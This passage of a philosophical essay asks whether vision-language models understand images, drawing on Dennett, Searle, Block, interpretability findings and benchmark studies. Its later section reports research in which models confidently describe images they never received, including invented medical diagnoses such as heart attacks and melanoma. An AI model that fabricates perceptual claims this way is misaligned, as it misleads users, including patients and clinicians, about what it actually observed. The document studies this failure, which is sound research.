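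The two programmers who built the boxes then explain that each spent years filling a database with truths about everything from baseball to biology. Button *a* makes the first computer choose a truth from its database, translate it into English and send it. The second computer translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. The red light indicates a true sentence, the green light a false one, and the amber light a string that isn't a proper English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can write a string that turns on the red light, such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts".

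Dennett accepts that the red strings must share some purely formal property, since the boxes are only computers. But a description of that property would be hopelessly complicated. Only the meaning of the strings gives a short explanation that also covers new cases.

We can think of a captioning network as the second box, with a camera in place of the first. If we collected every image file for which a model answers "yes" to "Is a man riding a horse?", one might show a jockey from behind and another a cowboy at dusk. If a photographer takes a step to the left, most of the 2.4 million numbers in the file may change while the answer stays the same. The files must share some property of their pixels. We can describe what they have in common in seven words, "They show a man riding a horse", but probably nobody could describe it in terms of pixels in much less space than the network's weights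 take up.

In Dennett's story, however, the regularity fails only about once in a billion presses. A captioning network makes more mistakes, and a different description may account for them better. If the network also answers "yes" for men leading horses, then "they show a man near a horse" is just as short and predicts its answers better. Dennett's argument gives us a reason to describe the network's behaviour in terms of what its images show, but we need experiments to find the best description.

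In the blog post *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, jacktlab applies the story to language models. A small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. Jacktlab argues that it couldn't have memorised them all, so it must have found compact ways to predict text, and that modelling what people mean is the most efficient way to do that. This is a good argument against wholesale memorising, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts such as "near a horse", which are also compact.

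Some philosophers in Dennett's story object that the boxes have only imitation meaning. The two programmers ask whether the philosophers would say the same if the programmers had been hiding inside the boxes, following the same scheme. Dennett answers that a programmer's brain is also a physical device that responds to the form of the strings, so it too would have an equally complicated formal description.

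### Derived aboutness in people

Most people who say that a network has only derived aboutness assume that we have the original kind. Dennett denies that we do. His *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* describes an American drinks machine that goes into a state *Q* when it accepts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into *Q*, and we call that a mistake. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size and weight. The mechanism is unchanged, but *Q* now indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Only the purposes of the people who use the machine determine which of its states are mistakes.

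Dennett also imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder never considered, but its states still get their aboutness from the builder's purposes. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, Dennett describes us as survival machines for our genes, designed by natural selection. He thinks that if the robot's aboutness is derived, ours is too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed this idea, because he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

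If Dennett is right, we can't deny that a network understands the beach just because its aboutness comes from its engineers. Selection theorists such as Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject that reason, but they think training can give a network's states aboutness that doesn't depend on an interpreter. For Dennett, when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is correct, and so no fact about what its states mean. If every training photograph of a horse also showed grass, there might be no fact about whether the network's state stood for horses or grass. Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, traces her disagreement with Dennett to his treating the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, which always leaves him some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes.

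Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, objects that Dennett needs natural selection to explain why we have the traits we do. Some philosophers of biology, including Elliott Sober, deny that selection can explain this. Suppose an animal inherits sharp teeth from its mother, who got them by mutation, while its blunt-toothed uncle died young. Mutation and inheritance explain the animal's teeth, and the uncle's death makes no difference. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over generations. Nanay's objection therefore depends on an unsettled dispute. It also doesn't carry over to training, which repeatedly changes the weights of a single network rather than merely eliminating bad networks.

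A simpler objection is that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. The people who built the drinks machine meant it to detect quarters, but nobody meant an eye to detect anything. If our intentionality came from a mindless process, calling it derived seems misleading. But this wouldn't help Searle much, because a mindless process would then have produced original intentionality, and he would have to explain why training a network couldn't.

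### What one caption shows

On an ability-based account, a correct caption is one performance, and it exercises only a small part of the ability to understand a scene. Chen and colleagues list several abilities that philosophers have treated as central to understanding. Here is how some of them apply to our photograph:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising instances | Telling that the man is riding |
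| Identifying connections | Seeing that the man moves because the horse does |
| Making predictions | Expecting the next wave to wet the horse's hooves |
| Answering counterfactual questions | Working out what would have happened if the saddle had slipped |
| Comparing explanations | Deciding whether spray or rain made the man's coat wet |

A system that can only produce captions shows the first ability and perhaps a little of the second. It might have the others too, but we would have no evidence of them.

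Understanding comes in degrees on this account, because an ability can be more or less broad and more or less reliable. One simple way to measure a system's understanding of a subject *T* is

*U*(*T*) = Σ over questions *q* about *T* of *w*(*q*) × *P*(the system answers *q* correctly)

where the weights *w*(*q*) add up to 1 and reflect how much each question matters. One correct caption is evidence about a single term in this sum.

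A system may also understand some subjects better than others. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about beaches, such as what the tide will do to the hoofprints, but only 60% of questions about occlusion (one thing hiding part of another), such as where the rider's other leg is when the horse hides it. A second model scores 80% on both. If the two subjects count equally, the second model understands the scene better, by 80% to 77.5%. If occlusion counts for only a tenth, the first model understands it better, by 91.5% to 80%. Comparing models with different strengths therefore requires deciding how much each subject matters.

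Speed can also be part of an ability. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) imagines two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he thinks we might reasonably call it a mind but not call the slow one a mind. The man who needed about 127 years to calculate one token could not warn a rider about a wave in time.

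### Thermostats

A common objection to Dennett's account is that it counts far too many things as believers. Dennett himself says the strategy works on clams, thermostats and even, to a small extent, lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very simple case of a believer, but he thinks its states mean hardly anything. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most it could believe is that something is too *F* or too *G*. If engineers gave it an eye that could recognise shivering people, an ear that could hear complaints, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs the device could do. Eventually we couldn't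 think of anything its states could be about except heat and this particular room. Dennett sees no point in this process where real belief suddenly begins.

Extra connections help narrow down what a system's labels stand for. Suppose a system has three labels, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and our photograph contains a man, a horse and some sand. Without further connections, all 3! = 6 ways of pairing the labels with the things are equally good. If the system treats *Z* as holding up *Y*, and *Y* as holding up *X*, only one pairing fits the photograph. The labels would also fit an apple, a plate and a table, but the plate no longer fits if the system also treats *Y* as something that gallops.

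Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter requirement he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. Saying that it wants food brings together facts that otherwise have little in common. By this standard a thermostat has no beliefs, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A vision-language model is harder to classify, because the same few kinds of arithmetic produce all its answers but don't explain why it gives the same answer for the jockey and the cowboy.

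### From a list of answers to an ability

Any list of performances is finite, but an ability covers cases that nobody has tried. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to keep adding 2. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks this is going on in the same way. The first 500 answers fit two rules equally well:

*f*(*n*) = 2*n*

*g*(*n*) = 2*n* if *n* ≤ 500, and 4*n* − 1,000 if *n* > 500

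Similarly, a thousand correct answers about riders may fit both "riding" and "near a horse".

A defender of the ability-based account can reply that the ability includes what the system would do in cases beyond the list, and that some of those cases will distinguish the two rules. In Chen and colleagues' example of falling objects, the look-up table outscores the formula *d* = ½*gt*² by 83% to 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, it returns nothing for 1.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 11 metres. On an ability-based account, a program that uses the formula can therefore have the better understanding. This reply depends on the table having gaps, and Ned Block imagined a look-up machine without any.

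Researchers look inside a system partly because it is hard to infer an ability from a list of answers. Something in the weights presumably explains why a model would give certain answers to new questions. An ability theorist can agree, just as muscles explain a person's strength although being strong means being able to lift things. Finding a rule inside the system wouldn't completely solve Wittgenstein's problem, since a pupil who had the formula 2*n* in mind could still misapply it after 1,000.

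A model's performance can also understate or overstate its abilities. A model may fail to recognise riding because the photograph is too small to show the horse clearly, or succeed because the test photographs were in its training data. Chen and colleagues warn that even top models overfit to popular benchmarks and struggle when the data change slightly. An ability-based account can allow for both kinds of error. A swimmer with cramp still has the ability to swim, and a student who saw the exam paper in advance may know very little chemistry. But a model's defenders might blame every failure on the conditions, so they should say in advance under what conditions the model ought to succeed.

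### Useful descriptions and true ones

It may be useful to treat a model as understanding a scene even if it doesn't. Navigators get good results by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists.

Robert Nozick raised a related worry about Dennett's account. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict everything we do from the motions of particles, without supposing that we believe anything. If having beliefs depends on whether an observer needs the intentional stance, we would have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

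Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement a stockbroker makes in ordering 500 shares, but might not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling hears a woman on the phone ask her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't see how the Earthling did it. Dennett holds that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

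This answers Nozick, but the comparison with the stars is still a problem for Dennett. The stars' movements also follow a real pattern, but that doesn't make the sphere real. Dennett needs to say that belief is different, because having a belief is just fitting the right pattern, while the sphere would have to be an actual object in the sky. Searle would reply that understanding, like the sphere, requires more than a pattern.

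In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett argues that Searle's alternative has a worse problem. Searle allowed that a device made of silicon chips might match all of a brain's inputs and outputs in real time and still lack intentionality. Dennett asks how we could then know that other people have it. For example, the brains of left-handed people might only imitate understanding, and we couldn't find out by asking them, because they would give the same answers either way.

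Searle calls this view behaviourism. Dennett replies that by "behaviour" he means everything observers can detect, including what happens in someone's gut or RNA. He also thinks that only some internal structures could give a system enough varied abilities. His account can therefore consider what happens inside a captioning network. But if two networks gave the same answers by different internal processes, he would have to say whether the difference mattered to what they understood.

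## The view that it depends on what happens inside the network

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could respond identically in every situation even if only one was intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses. He rejected the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

### A table of every picture

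People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one in which the second speaker always answers sensibly, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would do well in an hour-long Turing test.

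He extends the machine to vision by imagining Martians whose eyes deliver black-and-white pictures made of dots. Only finitely many such pictures of a given size are possible, so programmers could prepare a response to each. A captioning machine could likewise use a table that pairs every possible image file with a good caption, such as "a man riding a horse along a beach" for our photograph. To handle follow-up questions, the table would also need an entry for each image combined with each possible conversation about it.

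Each of the 2.4 million numbers in an image file can take 256 values, so the number of possible files has about 5.8 million digits. Block estimates that his list of conversations would have roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is far fewer but still more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block supports his verdict with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant himself. Similarly, if the table contains a witty caption, one of the programmers thought of it. But if engineers built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine with what it worked out. He rules out only one kind of processing, so he doesn't require a machine to think as we do. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that the table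 lacks.

A defender of the ability-based account may object that nobody could build such a table. Block replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and that one logically possible exception refutes such a claim. The defender could then require, for example, that the system avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this is a condition on internal processing, so a defender who adds it concedes Block's main point.

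The argument matters less for real networks, because they are too small to work like Block's machine. A network with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 64 billion bits. If a caption takes 400 bits, the network could store at most 160 million captions, with no room for the pictures. It therefore has to treat many different pictures alike, and whether it understands them may depend on which ones it treats alike.

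### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues compare a table of falling distances with the formula *d* = ½*gt*². When air resistance hardly matters, the two can give exactly the same answers for times in the table. But the formula represents how distance depends on time, while the table contains only pairs of numbers. On a model-based account, that internal difference is enough to give the system with the formula a better understanding than the system with the table.

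The difference would show up on the Moon, where *g* is about 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. If we change that one number, the formula gives the new distance for any time, such as 7.2 metres for a three-second fall instead of 44.1. With the table, someone would have to measure every distance again.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) turns this into a definition. A system understands a domain if it has a structure-sensitive model that helps it predict and compress the data, and its understanding is deeper if the model is more accurate and more compressed. On this definition, even mistakes can be a sign of understanding if they follow a pattern. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it always overestimates the distance, and by more in longer falls, whereas a misprint in the table affects one entry and has no bearing on the others.

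The model doesn't have to be a written formula. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), an athlete who consistently catches a ball has in effect internalised a model of how balls fly, even without training in physics. For our photograph, a network could use a single internal state representing what is resting on what to answer both "Are his feet on the ground?" and "What is holding him up?", whereas a table would need a separate entry for each question.

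### Captioning by matching

Researchers once had practical reasons to suspect that captioning networks worked rather like tables. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *End-to-end Image Captioning Exploits Multimodal Distributional Similarity*, proposed that these networks match a new image to similar training images and build a caption from theirs. To test this, they kept the same decoder, based on Karpathy and Fei-Fei's design, and varied only what it received about each image. They trained it on 82,783 photographs from a standard collection called MSCOCO and tested it on 5,000 others. Here are some of the CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100:

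| What the decoder received | Numbers per image | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 300 | 7 |
| Output of an image network, ResNet152 | 2,048 | 74 |
| The same output, compressed | 80 | 75 |
| Counts of 80 kinds of object, from human labels | 80 | 81 |
| The same counts, disguised by random vectors | 120 | 80 |

The decoder did best when its only input was object counts. For our photograph, it would receive a 1 for "person", a 1 for "horse" and 78 zeros, since "beach" is not one of the 80 kinds of object. It would receive the same numbers for a man leading a horse through a field, so it would output the same caption. The word "riding" could come only from the words that usually appear in captions about a person and a horse.

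For the disguised counts, Madhyastha and colleagues gave each kind of object *o* a random vector *φₒ* of 120 numbers and represented an image as

*v* = Σ over objects *o* of *count*(*o*) × *φₒ*

They were most surprised by how well the decoder did with these noisy-looking vectors. But 80 random vectors in 120 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so multiplying *v* by a single suitable matrix recovers all the counts exactly. The decoder therefore had as much information as before, in a different code.

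They also tested a version that used ResNet152 on Flickr30k, a collection with somewhat different photographs and longer captions. Its score fell from 74 to 29. Two more advanced captioning networks of the time scored 35 and 34. Only 8.6% of the words in the new test set were missing from the training vocabulary, so unfamiliar words could explain just part of the drop.

Madhyastha and colleagues concluded that the networks were matching images rather than understanding them. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't observe a network retrieving any particular training image. The object counts show that a decoder can score well without information about how objects relate, but a decoder that receives such information might still use it. Longer captions would also lower the score of any system that had learned to write short ones. Still, the networks of 2014 copied so many whole captions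 from their training data that "matching" fairly describes much of what they did.

Similar shortcuts still occur in small models. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (August 2026) describes a vision-language model for cybersecurity with fewer than 2 billion weights. Its developers concluded that fine-tuning had mostly taught it to look up answers based on a visual landmark, such as a status bar, and a question it had seen in training. When they showed it a table with rows that read "Client Hello" and "Server Hello, Certificate", it answered "reset_view". It did make some use of images, since it could transcribe some text it had never seen. This is a specialised model far smaller than the leading ones, which may not use the same shortcuts.

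### Objects without forces, minds or causes

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made a broader criticism in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (released in 2016, published in 2017). They distinguished recognising patterns from building models that explain what one sees. In their view, people start building such models as infants, helped by early expectations about how objects move and what other people are trying to do.

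They illustrated the criticism with captions from a 2015 network by Karpathy and Fei-Fei. One news photograph showed an airliner tilting steeply over a road as it crashed, and the network captioned it "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". It captioned a photograph of people caught in a storm "a group of people standing on top of a beach". Lake and his colleagues pointed out that the network had identified the main objects but missed the physical forces, the people's thoughts and feelings, and the causes of what was happening.

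A decoder that received only "one airplane" and guessed the rest might produce the same caption. A person who had never seen a crash would still know that a plane can't park on its side in mid-air, because even a rough model of weight and support is enough to recognise that something is wrong in an unfamiliar scene. The network may have seen few crashes in training, but that hardly excuses its caption.

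These captions are evidence about only one network, from 2015, and Lake and his colleagues chose them as illustrations. A good caption of the same photographs from a current model wouldn't show that the model understands them, because the photographs and their discussion have been online for ten years and the model might have learned the right answers there. Examining what happens inside a model is a more direct way to find out whether it represents forces or only familiar words.

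### Concepts, board positions and principles

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use its findings to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and each kind involves different connections.

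The most basic kind of understanding is conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. The leading hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers the layer computes for a particular input. If *x* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction for "horse", then *w* · *x* measures how strongly the network represents a horse.

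In 2024, researchers found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a vision-language model from Anthropic. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was the subject. When the researchers fixed its value at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers also identified millions of other directions, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to descriptions and images of trains, ferries and tunnels.

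A collection of concepts is not yet a scene, however, and pictures with several objects show why. Suppose a layer represented a picture by adding up the directions for everything in it. A brown horse next to a white dog would give

brown + horse + white + dog

and a white horse next to a brown dog would give the same total. Likewise, man + riding + horse doesn't distinguish our caption from "a horse riding a man". A vision-language model computes separate activations for each image token, so it can keep "brown" with the parts of the picture that show the horse. But to answer who is riding whom, it must bring those parts together without mixing up the objects. Finding directions for "man", "horse" and "riding" in a model doesn't show that it can do this.

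The second kind, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. Some are fixed, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and others change from moment to moment. The best evidence that a network can keep track of changing facts comes from Othello-GPT, the 2023 network that learned the board game from transcripts alone. In Othello, one move can flip discs in several directions, so a record of moves doesn't directly give each disc's colour. Training left out every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of the possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in them.

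They then trained a probe, a separate program that predicts some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe calculates *w* · *x* + *b* and gives one answer if the result is positive and another if it is negative. Linear probes for black and white discs often failed, while more complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. A second team found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Both teams also altered the model's internal board, for example by flipping or erasing a disc, and the model then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

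Othello-GPT can have separate directions for the possible contents of each square because the board always has the same 64 squares. A photograph has no fixed list of places or objects, so a network that describes scenes needs a more flexible way to represent what is where.

The third kind is principled understanding, which connects many facts through one rule. In another 2023 experiment, researchers trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

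The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it rotates by one amount and then the other, and a full turn takes care of the division. It gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly

score(*c*) = Σ over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where *k* takes five different values. Every term is at its highest when *c* is the correct answer. With only one value of *k*, a neighbouring answer might score almost as well, but adding the five terms together makes the correct answer stand out. The researchers confirmed the role of this method by disabling parts of the network.

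The network at first stored answers in something like a table and later computed them with something like an equation. It changed only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions. But remainders follow an exact rule, unlike a relation such as riding. The experiment shows that training can replace stored cases with a principle, but it doesn't show that training on captions has done this for scenes.

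### Information that a network doesn't use

Suppose a probe can distinguish, from a model's activations, whether the man in a photograph is riding his horse or leading it. This wouldn't show that the model represents riding, because we could also train a probe to make the same distinction from the photograph's pixels, and a file of pixels doesn't understand anything.

The algebra makes the problem clearer. Let the probe read the direction *w*, and suppose that the next step of the network depends on the activations only through *r* · *x*. If *r* and *w* are at right angles, then *r* · *w* = 0, and changing the activations by any amount *ε* along *w* gives

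*r* · (*x* + *εw*) = *r* · *x* + *ε*(*r* · *w*) = *r* · *x*

The next step and everything that depends on it stay the same. The probe could be right about every photograph even if what it reads has no effect on the caption.

Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate model. Experts can find jet streams in its numbers, although it has no variable for them, but we wouldn't say that it understands them. They think Othello-GPT is different, partly because simple probes can read its board, and partly because the directions for neighbouring squares tend to be close together. The second observation is weaker evidence, since earlier researchers found a fainter version of the pattern with random data. Neither observation shows that the model uses its board, but the experiments that altered its discs do, because its moves changed as the rules of Othello would predict.

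Researchers could run the same test on a vision-language model. They would change its internal state from "riding" to "leading", keep the photograph the same, and ask the model whether the man's feet are on the sand. If the answer changed from "no" to "yes", and the answer about the colour of the horse stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the state guides the model's answers about the scene.

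The size of the change matters too. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, points out that amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge direction beyond its normal range doesn't by itself establish how the model recognises the bridge in ordinary use. Wu also argues against dismissing probes. A successful probe shows that the information is available, which rules out some explanations of what the network is doing, but showing that the network uses the information requires further evidence.

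### Many mechanisms at once

A network with a good internal model may not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then. In logic problems, researchers have found mechanisms that correctly follow the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the conclusion sounds plausible outweigh them.

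In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare such a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors understand the evidence, while others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury delivers a single verdict, and an outsider can't tell from it whose notes mattered.

This affects what we can conclude from a mistake. Suppose a photograph shows a man leading a horse. One mechanism in the model correctly tracks who is where and adds 2 to the score for "leading". Another associates any man near a horse with riding and adds 3 to the score for "riding". If nothing else separates the two words, the model gives "riding" a probability of

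*e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*²) ≈ 0.73

and will probably output the wrong word, although one of its mechanisms had the scene right. With our photograph, both mechanisms would favour "riding", and the correct caption wouldn't reveal which of them made the difference.

People also use shortcuts, but Queloz and Beckmann think human abilities usually go together closely enough for us to infer one from another. Someone who can explain how riding works can generally also say what would happen if the saddle slipped. They argue that this inference is risky for language models. They would credit a model with understanding when sound mechanisms for the task exist in the model, activate reliably, and control its output. By this standard, a model might understand riding but not reflections in wet sand.

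They also give a practical reason to look inside the network. When a doctor has an unusual patient, a model's 95% score on a diagnosis test doesn't show whether the model relied on shortcuts that will fail for this patient. An ability theorist would recommend testing the model on similar patients, but it is hard to tell which patients are similar before knowing what is wrong with this one. Evidence about the model's mechanisms could help, although researchers can rarely provide it yet for a particular answer from a large model.

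### What a world model leaves out

Othello is a small, closed world. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes 2025 research on whether predictive AI models recover the structure of the systems they learn to predict. The models did so in the simplest simulations, but this ability declined quickly as the simulations became more complex.

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even an accurate world model can fall short of human understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one particular domino never falls. With a world model that tracks every domino, we can explain that the domino stayed up because none of its neighbours fell. But the explanation we want is that 641 is prime, and no domino's position represents that.

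Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about physics. A person could picture Niels Bohr's electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that he proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. In their view, that person doesn't yet understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

One could reply that a world model might include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that if we can add any abstract state we like, no failure could count against the idea that world models amount to understanding. This is a fair objection to adding states after the fact. But researchers can test whether a particular network has a particular abstract state by changing the state and seeing which answers change. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are already somewhat abstract, because they depend on whose turn it is as well as on the colour of a disc.

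Gupta and Pruthi don't deny that AI systems can understand, and they chose cases where the gap between tracking and understanding is widest. Grasping that a horse is carrying a man takes much less than understanding Bohr's theory. A model that tracked the rider, the horse and the sand, and used that information to answer questions, would have most of what it takes to understand the beach scene. But if it predicted each of the horse's movements without representing that the horse is afraid of water, it might still miss why the horse shies at every wave.

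Wu raises a different limit, which remains even if a network has a rich internal model and uses it well. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so that both can answer every question about the map, including new ones. Suppose both then receive reports about which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a new area, and only one can build a new map from them. No number of questions about the first map would have revealed this difference.

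Wu concludes that a representation can justify claims about how well a system applies what it already has, but that claims about how well it learns something new need further evidence. How the system learns also matters, because a model that can learn from a definition may not be able to learn from examples. A model might correctly label photographs of skijoring after reading that it is a sport in which a horse pulls a person on skis, yet fail to work out what the sport is from a set of labelled photographs.

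Beckmann and Queloz draw a related distinction between crystallised understanding, which a network retains from training, and fluid understanding, which involves finding a new principle when a problem requires one. Their example of remainders shows only crystallised understanding. Wu doesn't make the ability to learn new concepts a condition of having old ones. That would be a strange condition, because a retired groom who could no longer learn the rules of a new sport would still understand what the man on the beach is doing.

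## Whether the description comes from the image

Suppose a network captions a photograph "a man riding a horse along a beach", but would have output the same words for a blank image. Few people in this dispute would take that caption as a sign of understanding. On an ability-based account, a network that can describe scenes must give different descriptions for different scenes. On a model-based account, whatever the network represented about this scene didn't affect its words. A causal theorist could still say that "horse" refers to horses, but not that the caption is about the horse in the photograph.

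Researchers first encountered the problem in visual question answering, where a program receives a picture and a question about it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models could answer many questions in a popular collection from the wording alone, and rebalanced the collection to make guessing less effective. Models have changed a lot since then, but language priors still raise their scores.

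### Questions without their pictures

In *Mirage*, a study from Stanford, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories from radiology to street scenes, and sent them to models without attaching any images. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released by the end of 2025. GPT-5 then judged whether each response noted that the image was missing or expressed any doubt. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, a confident description of an image the model never received.

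On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd and read a Texas number plate as BYR 3342. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked what tissue a slide showed. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%.

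The software around a model also affects how often it reports that an image is missing. Models did so more often through their public chat interfaces than through the same companies' programming interfaces, but adding a line falsely stating that there was one attachment largely removed the difference. The researchers used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times for each kind. Across all five kinds, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported a normal result.

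Asadi and colleagues also tested how much of a model's benchmark score survives without pictures. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images, and defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

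These percentages include lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 72% on a four-option test with images and 54% without. Its mirage score is 54/72, or 75%. But random guessing would get 25%, so a fairer comparison subtracts that from both:

(54 − 25) / (72 − 25) = 29/47 ≈ 62%

The correction matters most for yes/no questions, the only kind in VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks. A model that scored 75% on such a test with images and 55% without them would have a mirage score of 73%, but only 20% after correction. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 (48%) of the 1,730 four-option questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems, without their images, and 76% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 63%, or 45% after correction.

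ReXVQA is a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of its practice questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also produced explanations that read as if they came from looking at an X-ray. This is mainly evidence that the benchmark's questions can often be answered without the image. The model had trained on many examples of how right and wrong answers are worded in this benchmark, which the radiologists presumably had not studied.

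Finally, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model proceeds as if a picture were there, it uses cues in the question that it doesn't use when guessing. That may be right, but the new instruction also asked the model to rely on its knowledge and write down its reasons, and either request could have affected the score.

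### What a blind score shows about a caption

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded from these results that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues are more careful, and say they don't claim that models never use images.

A model that can answer a question without the picture may still use the picture when it has one, just as someone who could guess the last word of a sentence may still read it. If a model's accuracy rises from 54% to 72% when it gets the images, the images changed the outcome on at least 18 questions in every hundred. For the other 54 correct answers, we can't tell from the scores whether the model used the image, the wording or both. So if a model that hasn't seen our photograph answers "horse" when asked what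 the man is riding, we know it can get the answer from the question, but not where it gets the answer when the photograph is attached.

Another Stanford experiment provides better evidence. The researchers removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image, then tested the three models on the rest with images. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, the models scored between 67% and 73%. The questions' wording and luck can't easily explain those scores, so the models must have been getting a good deal of information from the images. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, they scored only 15% to 23%, about what random guessing would achieve, so they evidently made hardly any use of the images on those questions.

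The removals are less damning than they sound. The researchers discarded about three quarters of MMMU-Pro, but three models guessing independently at random would have led them to discard 58% (1 − 0.75³) of any four-option test.

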